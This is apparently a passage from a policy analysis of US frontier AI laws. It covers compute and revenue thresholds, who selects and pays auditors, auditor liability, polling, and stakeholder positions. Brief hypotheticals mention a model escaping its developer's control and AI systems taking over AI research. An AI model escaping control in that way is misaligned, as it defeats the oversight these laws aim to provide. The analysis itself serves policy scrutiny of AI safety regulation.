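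| FRONTIER Act (July), IVO assessment | The same test at $5 billion and $10 billion | Whether safeguards are adequate | Developer, from licensed bodies | Redacted report published; emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| South Korea | High-impact uses and frontier systems | Nothing compulsory | Company, if it volunteers | Ministry can order corrections |
| Vietnam | Listed high-risk uses | Conformity with the law, for a few systems | Provider, from registered or recognised bodies | Nobody may use the system until it passes |

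Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would have the government assign the evaluators and let it order corrections.

### Revenue and spending

Suppose a frontier model developer has $400 million in annual revenue and has spent $3 billion on AI over the past three years. Its revenue is below the states' $500 million threshold, so it would not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would count as a large developer and need both.

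Conversely, a retailer with $40 billion in annual sales that had spent $600 million on AI, including one frontier model, would be large under the state laws, which count all of a company's revenue. Its AI spending would keep it out of the federal tier.

Spending is a better guide to danger than revenue because it pays for the computing power and staff that produce capable models. Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply, but it is easier to verify because companies already report it for tax. To report its spending, a company that trains models and serves customers from the same data centre would have to decide how much of the cost counts as AI development. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer just below $1 billion in spending could reach the threshold by testing its models more thoroughly.

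### The 10²⁶ line

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act use the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than this. His count, like the legal threshold, includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

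Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, points out that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and needs a framework. But it could release a Claude model below the threshold without a transparency report, and the state laws would not require an incident report if that model escaped Anthropic's control.

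Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that reliance on the compute threshold had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A lower threshold might not have been enough to cover the breach, because California's narrow definition of an incident was also an obstacle.

The computing-power threshold will probably miss more models over time. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability about threefold. If that happened every year, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 10²⁵ in 2029.

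The FRONTIER Act would make this hard to correct. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the July text would allow the Under Secretary only to raise it. Allowing only increases makes some sense for the revenue threshold, because inflation would otherwise bring in smaller companies. But Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold whenever training became more efficient.

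Developers usually keep their training compute confidential, so an outsider who finds no transparency report for a model cannot tell whether the law required one. Under New York City's hiring law, outsiders likewise could not tell whether a missing audit had been required.

### Other ways to draw the line

IT之家 reports that since June Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish expects the threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he believes the company trains models more efficiently than they do.

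The technology investor David Sacks objected in October that a bill written by Anthropic with this threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection has some merit if compute is the only test, since more start-ups will be able to afford 10²⁵ operations as chips get cheaper. A revenue or spending test would exempt most of them, but also a small company that had cheaply trained a dangerous model.

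Legislators could measure ability directly. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. If the top score rose from 60 to 80 in a year, this would cover every system that scored at least 60. If it rose only from 79 to 80, a system scoring 78 would not be covered, though it would be almost as capable as the best. The definition also misses specialised systems, such as a biology model that does badly on general tests, and it would give developers that wanted to avoid regulation a reason to make their models score worse.

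Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as one basis for voluntary limits on AI progress. Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A legal threshold based on loss would therefore not reflect abilities gained in that stage.

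A regulator could also decide case by case, as the European Commission does when it designates large platforms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that officials with technical expertise could quickly exempt systems that a crude threshold covered by mistake. This would work only if the agency employed such officials, and companies would lobby and sue over its decisions.

Using different tests for different duties would avoid some of these problems. A spending test suits frameworks and audits, which concern the whole company. For transparency reports, which concern a single model, legislators could set a low compute threshold and let officials exempt weak models and add strong ones.

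### What the auditor judges

A developer can rewrite its own framework but not a statutory duty. However, legislators can only write duties for things they can specify in advance, such as a publication deadline. An adequacy assessment can cover more than that, but assessors have little experience to draw on. Brundage and colleagues found that outsiders had done little work on whether safeguards were sufficient against a clearly defined threat.

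They conclude from financial auditing that companies learn to satisfy checklists without becoming safer, and that auditors should therefore combine standard evidence requirements with professional judgement. But who chose the auditor matters more when a law allows more judgement.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act draft would have had one licensed body check both compliance and adequacy for every large developer. The July bill splits these tasks, which spares mid-sized developers the harder assessment. The two checks would overlap at the very largest developers, because the report a developer sends the government after each assessment must include the IVO's view of whether the developer followed its framework, which the compliance auditor also judges. This duplication would cost money, but a disagreement between the two would give officials a reason to look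 more closely.

Regulators could also take a middle course by requiring every framework to contain a few minimum promises, such as retesting for dangerous abilities after each major update. An auditor could check these without weighing a model's benefits against possible deaths. The FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks could work this way if the Under Secretary made them specific.

### The Gujarat experiment

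The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a study conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves.

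The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In one, 240 factories kept the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes over two years:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

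Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so incentives mattered as well as the choice of firm. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

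AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, and it may be stronger because they might have only a few possible clients. A Gujarat auditor who lost one client could find another among hundreds of factories.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that random assignment would work alone. A second team could repeat the measurements by sampling the same chimney. A second auditor could likewise check whether an AI developer ran a promised test, but two honest experts could disagree about whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder still, because people may not find out whether an auditor was right until a disaster happens.

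Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. Even with so few auditors, a regulator could choose among three or four qualified organisations and pay the one it chose from a levy on developers. The developer would then have to share confidential information with an auditor it had not picked, so the regulator would also need to vet each organisation's security.

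The FRONTIER Act already contains a possible version of the repeat measurements, since it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The July text does not require a different IVO to carry it out, but the check would lose most of its value if the same IVO did both assessments.

### What financial auditing adds

Public companies in the United States still choose and pay their auditors, despite a long history of scandals. Brundage and colleagues recount that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. A critical audit would have put both fees at risk, and the auditors sometimes had to examine arrangements that their own firm had helped design.

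In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work. According to Brundage and colleagues, the board's inspectors have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking, and audits in general have a weak record of detecting fraud.

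Legislators writing AI laws could easily copy the consulting ban and the independent committee. The Illinois law does not clearly cover consulting fees and has no equivalent of the oversight board. Problems continued after 2002, which suggests that such rules would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

Financial auditors can also trace a figure back to a record, because US law has required public companies to keep accurate books since 1977. AI auditors lack an equivalent. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time. The July text requires developers to keep audit reports and supporting material, but it does not specify what they must record when they decide to release a model, so an auditor who arrives ten months later may have to rely on people's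 memories.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have strong reasons to want accurate estimates of risk, though their paper does not recommend any one payment model. But an insurer that has covered a developer for up to $500 million loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it would have little reason to pay for a close study of the worst cases.

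### What happens to the findings

Every law that requires publication also allows redaction, and readers rarely know how much a redaction matters. METR's agreement for its November assessment of Anthropic allowed METR to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on information that Anthropic had removed. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to describe and justify its redactions but does not give the assessor a similar right to comment. Adding one would warn readers when the published evidence did not support the conclusion, without revealing any secrets.

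The argument for corrective orders is that publicity alone may not make a developer fix a problem. A regulator should issue these orders, not the auditor. An auditor whose report could directly halt a product would come under intense pressure to soften the report, whereas a regulator can hear the developer's side and defend its decision in court.

Fines are a weaker substitute, and their size depends on how courts count violations. A developer that went a year without a required audit could owe up to $365 million under the FRONTIER Act, because each day is a new violation. In Illinois it might owe only $1 million if a court counted the missed audit as a single violation. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing about the earlier federal draft, suggested the state laws might be tougher because they do not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

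Allowing audit findings as evidence in lawsuits helps victims but gives developers a reason to prefer cautious auditors. US aviation law offers a compromise. Lawyers suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of a crash, but they can generally use its investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly let victims use an auditor's record of which tests the developer ran, while keeping the auditor's recommendations out of court. But those recommendations may be the best proof that the developer ignored a warning.

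### Auditor liability or immunity

The FRONTIER Act would make licensed IVOs almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. The case for some protection goes back at least to *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for ordinary negligence because it feared that one careless mistake could leave accountants owing unlimited sums to people they had never dealt with. The court still allowed claims for fraud, and Congress later let investors in newly issued securities sue auditors who had approved misleading accounts without a reasonable investigation.

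AI audits involve even larger sums. Suppose a model causes $10 billion in damage and a court holds the auditor responsible for 5% of it, or $500 million. If the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected cost is $50,000 a year, which an auditor could add to its fee. But a nonprofit with $5 million in assets could not pay the $500 million, and insurers might not cover it.

That is a reason to limit auditors' liability rather than abolish it. An auditor with $5 million can lose no more than that, so the threat of a $500 million judgment deters it little more than a $5 million one would. A law could cap damages at an amount that insurers would cover and require auditors to buy the insurance. Careless auditors would then pay higher premiums or be unable to get insured.

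Liability can cause problems even when it is capped. Auditors might protect themselves by failing models that are safe, or by filling reports with so many caveats that nobody could act on them. Courts would also struggle to decide whether a better audit would have prevented a disaster, since the developer might have ignored it. These problems are worst for adequacy assessments.

The July text gives immunity to any IVO that follows the rules, even if it misses an obvious danger. This can affect quality by rewarding the kind of box-ticking that inspectors have found in financial audits. The threat of losing its licence would counter this only if the Under Secretary were willing to revoke licences when few replacements existed.

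The bill models this immunity on the vaccine law, which also provides a federal fund for people seriously injured by the protected products. The July text provides no such fund. Victims could still sue the developer, but a catastrophe might cost more than the developer could pay.

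## Which proposals win support across views of AI risk

People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can want the same law for different reasons. Disclosure rules have the broadest support, followed by outside audits. Experts with opposing views of AI also agree on protecting independent researchers, but few companies or politicians have campaigned for such protection.

### Four views of the risk

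Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* describes AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. Much of this could happen inside a company before it released anything, so they want auditors to examine models during training and the public to learn quickly about new abilities and safety incidents. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* argues that if AI advances this fast, transparency may be the only way for outsiders to tell whether companies are responding adequately.

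The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They think slow adoption and the need for real-world experience will limit its effects, however well models do in the laboratory. They admit they might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. Disclosure and audits would help show whether that was happening, and safe harbours would let more people do safety research.

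Other campaigners are more concerned about harm that AI already does. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, wants tougher rules for technology companies and opposes blocking state laws, especially those that protect children online. An audit that measures discrimination, like New York City's, is more useful to these campaigners than an Illinois audit of catastrophic risk. They also have much to gain from a research safe harbour, because outsiders can test a released chatbot for bias without access to company secrets.

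Trade associations worry that regulation will slow innovation. NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that compliance takes money away from AI capabilities and safety research. It warned that audits would deter investors and harm start-ups most, though the Illinois audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. NetChoice did not mention protection for independent researchers in its testimony, and the bill did not offer any.

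Some people who favour light regulation accept audits. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by government-supervised private bodies would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

### What the joint statements endorse

Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about California's SB 1047. A few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed it, they published a joint proposal, Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). It contains four measures, which could be legal duties or voluntary commitments:

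- Developers tell the public when they first observe a major new ability in a model, perhaps anonymously through a government body.
- They publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow.
- They publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models will not cause a catastrophe, with redactions where necessary.
- Whistleblowers get legal protection.

Ball and Kokotajlo wanted the public and scientists to scrutinise safety cases, but they ruled out requiring regulatory approval. Their proposal includes neither audits nor a research safe harbour.

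A year later, Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, published in Asterisk. The collaboration was surprising because Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, had explained why it was hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. The essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, endorses all three tools, but some more strongly than others. It states that frontier developers "should be required to be transparent" about their safety measures. It also states that independent auditors "should regularly evaluate" systems during and at the end of training, which does not clearly call for a legal duty. Finally, it supports safe harbours for independent researchers and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

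The essay does not propose giving anyone the power to block a release. It does include one agreed limit on the use of AI: current systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), written by experts advising the state, had already supported transparency, third-party assessment and a safe harbour for researchers. Of these, SB 53 adopted only transparency. Brundage and colleagues, including Ball, also support both audits with deep access and conditional legal and technical protection for researchers.

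Some newer statements call for more than information. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other senior figures at AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder, it calls for the tools to slow AI development if necessary, but not for a pause. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals (Fortune, 2026).

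In September the lead sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws urged AI companies to agree on a way to pace development that third parties could verify. They called such coordination "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). None of their laws requires it, so they evidently do not think transparency and audits are enough.

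### What the polls asked

Several American polls cover these proposals. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. A week later, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reports on a poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 people in June and July.

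| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Require companies to publish safety test results | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support, 11% oppose |
| Verasight | Let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk | 80% support |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
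| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary government review | 65% to 22% |
| ARI | Mandatory, voluntary or no testing | 71%, 17% and 12% |
| Gallup | Who should test AI before release (more than one answer possible) | Independent experts 72%, government 48%, each company 37% |
| Annenberg | How much the government has done to regulate AI | Too little 68%, about right 22%, too much 8% |

The polls consistently find majority support, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Verasight's 89% came from people who had to support or oppose each rule, and its published results show no "not sure" option. The AI Policy Institute recorded unsure answers and found that 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release. The two questions also described different rules, so the missing option explains only part of the gap.

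People's answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% preferred banning local data centres to allowing them without AI rules. When the alternative was data centres with safety and other rules, support for the ban fell to 38%. Likewise, the 78% support for mandatory standards came from a question that contrasted protection against biological weapons and loss of control with leaving all responsibility to users. A poll that described the likely costs of audits might find less support.

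A University of Maryland survey presented arguments for and against regulating AI that makes decisions about people. Majorities of 59% to 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Even so, 79% favoured requiring these systems to pass a government test before use. This is better evidence that support can persist after people hear opposing arguments than a poll that presents none, though the test concerned discrimination and security, not catastrophic risk.

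The gap between parties also varies with the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Annenberg found a much larger gap, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying the government had done too little. This may be because Annenberg's respondents were judging a government led by a Republican president.

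In a Gallup survey, 97% of Americans wanted AI safety to be subject to rules, but only 54% said the US government should write the rules for companies, and 53% wanted companies to write shared rules together. Public Citizen's memo cites the 97% figure as evidence that the public wants aggressive regulation, which makes the poll sound more decisive than it is.

The AI Policy Institute's result on state laws can also be read in two ways. The institute reports that just 16% would bar states from regulating AI and that 70% want states to keep at least some authority. But most of that 70% would let states act only until Congress passes a law. Adding them to the 16% gives 66% who appear willing to let federal rules replace state ones at some point.

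Many people also have no settled view on particular cases. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. The polls are therefore strong evidence that voters want outside checks, but weak evidence that they support any particular audit clause. None of these results concerns protection for independent researchers.

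### What companies did

Anthropic originally argued that disclosure would help policymakers decide whether further regulation was needed, but by 2026 it was supporting compulsory audits in Illinois. Capitol Wolf reports that Anthropic, the campaign group Secure AI, a state agency and Senate Republicans all contributed to amendments to SB 315. The amendments clarified who could be an auditor, protected confidential information and moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028. Some of these changes made the law easier on developers, but the clearer rules on auditors addressed a reasonable criticism.

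Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also opposed the Illinois liability shield bill, which OpenAI backed. Anthropic's record on audits largely matches its public position, but its redactions to METR's November work show that it still wants control over some of what outsiders publish.

OpenAI has changed its position more, from opposing SB 53 to endorsing the Illinois audits and asking California for a stronger law. In July its chief global affairs officer named safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits as the essential parts of a state law (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). He called for states to copy one another until Congress sets a national standard, and warned against "policy creep" beyond these elements. Following this advice would reduce compliance costs, but it would also discourage states from adopting something stronger,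 such as an adequacy assessment.

In September OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirements. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal audit mandate. It may have been the first time OpenAI backed one in a specific bill, but OpenAI's Lehane had already called for federal audit requirements in July.

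Most trade associations opposed Illinois's SB 315. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked Governor Pritzker to veto the bill and, as Virginia had chosen to do, study whether credible auditors existed. The CTA, which represents consumer technology companies, wanted Illinois to wait for evidence from other states' laws.

NetChoice's response to the federal draft suggests that it objected to more than the lack of standards. The draft would have set up a licensing system for auditors, but NetChoice still criticised its "aggressive auditing regime" and warned about trade secrets, according to Roll Call. In Illinois, NetChoice had asked legislators to remove the audit clause if they would not reject the whole bill, so it would have preferred a law with only disclosure duties to one that also required audits.

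Opponents of audits were more successful in New York, where audits were removed from the RAISE Act. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the removal to negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

### What governments did

The White House's opposition to state AI laws is not a reliable guide to its view of audits. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a frontier AI bill by the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia failed in the state Senate after the administration wrote a letter against it. The White House's SI Force later demanded outside audits.

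In September a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and public findings after AI incidents, but they also wanted states to continue overseeing the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026). They have a direct interest in preserving state oversight because attorneys general enforce many of the laws that preemption would displace.

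### Support for audits without preemption

Several safety groups supported the FRONTIER Act's audits but objected to its effect on state laws. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the preemption of state laws would start long before the federal audits and never expire. He also feared that courts might apply it to state laws protecting patients and consumers.

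Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that the government take charge of outside checks until there are enough private assessors. Under this plan, federal law could displace state rules only within a narrow area, and only if the federal system met ARI's minimum conditions. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

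The sponsors' changes between June and July won over some critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had criticised the June draft, called the July bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to *What They're Saying* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI audits, also welcomed the narrower preemption and stronger audit provisions.

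Congress could lose other supporters by narrowing preemption further. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the July bill partly because it would set a single federal standard. OpenAI also supports state audits on the assumption that similar state laws will lead to a single federal standard. Trahan's November revision, which would let stronger state laws survive, may therefore satisfy ARI but lose some who liked the July version.

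### How the three tools rank

Disclosure has the broadest support. It appears in the Ball and Kokotajlo proposal, the *Common Ground* essay, all three state frontier laws and OpenAI's list of essentials. Even this support has limits, since OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed.

Audits come second. They are as popular as disclosure in Verasight's poll, and two leading developers support them, but trade associations have organised against them.

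Protection for independent researchers ranks third, more because politicians neglect it than because many groups oppose it. The *Common Ground* essay, the Californian expert report and the 2024 open letter endorse it, but Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, Lehane's list, ARI's minimum conditions and the FRONTIER Act omit it. It may be as popular as audits among experts, but there is little evidence of what the public thinks.

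### Information and the power to stop a release

One explanation is that people agree on measures that produce information but disagree about measures that let someone stop a release. People with opposite expectations can both find information useful because each side thinks it will prove them right. The expert statements fit this explanation well. Ball and Kokotajlo agreed on publishing safety cases but ruled out government approval of them.

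The public draws this distinction much less sharply. In Verasight's poll, 89% supported disclosure (55% strongly) and 80% supported a federal power to block risky systems (45% strongly). An early 2025 AI Policy Institute poll, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, found 73% support for safety rules that included government approval before deployment.

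The explanation also fails for companies, since trade associations fought the Illinois audit requirement even though an audit there cannot stop a release. Companies may care more about controlling the information. A developer writes its own transparency report, but an auditor can contradict it, and an independent researcher can publish without the developer choosing the researcher or the question. This would explain why companies accept disclosure most readily. Even so, senior figures at AI companies have asked for tools to slow development, perhaps because a restriction that also binds rivals puts a company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone.

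### Different meanings of "audit"

People who all support audits can disagree about what the auditor should examine. They can also disagree on each of the questions that CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* uses to compare proposals: which risks a proposal addresses, who does the work and whether the tools would achieve their aims.

| Supporter | What the outsider would judge | Possible consequence |
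|---|---|---|
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Whether a developer's key disclosures are accurate | Accountability under a common standard |
| Ball | Whether a developer meets a private certifier's standards | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Fathom | Whether safeguards adequately reduce catastrophic risk | Government pressure to fix gaps early |
| Asterisk essay | Whether systems are safe during and after training | Not specified |
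| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Whether a developer meets government standards and its systems are safe | Restriction or suspension of a model in serious cases |

A developer with a weak safety framework could pass an audit of its disclosures but fail an assessment by Fathom's or ARI's standards. Under Ball's scheme, certification by a lenient certifier might protect it from lawsuits. Broad support for audits therefore does not mean broad support for a particular safety standard.

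Some agreement remains, because every version would let someone outside the company check its claims. Hammond and Fathom both supported the FRONTIER Act, even though it combines a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment. But Hammond values the bill as light-touch regulation, while Fathom wants the government to be able to make developers fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. They may find it harder to agree once an assessor judges a popular model's safeguards inadequate.
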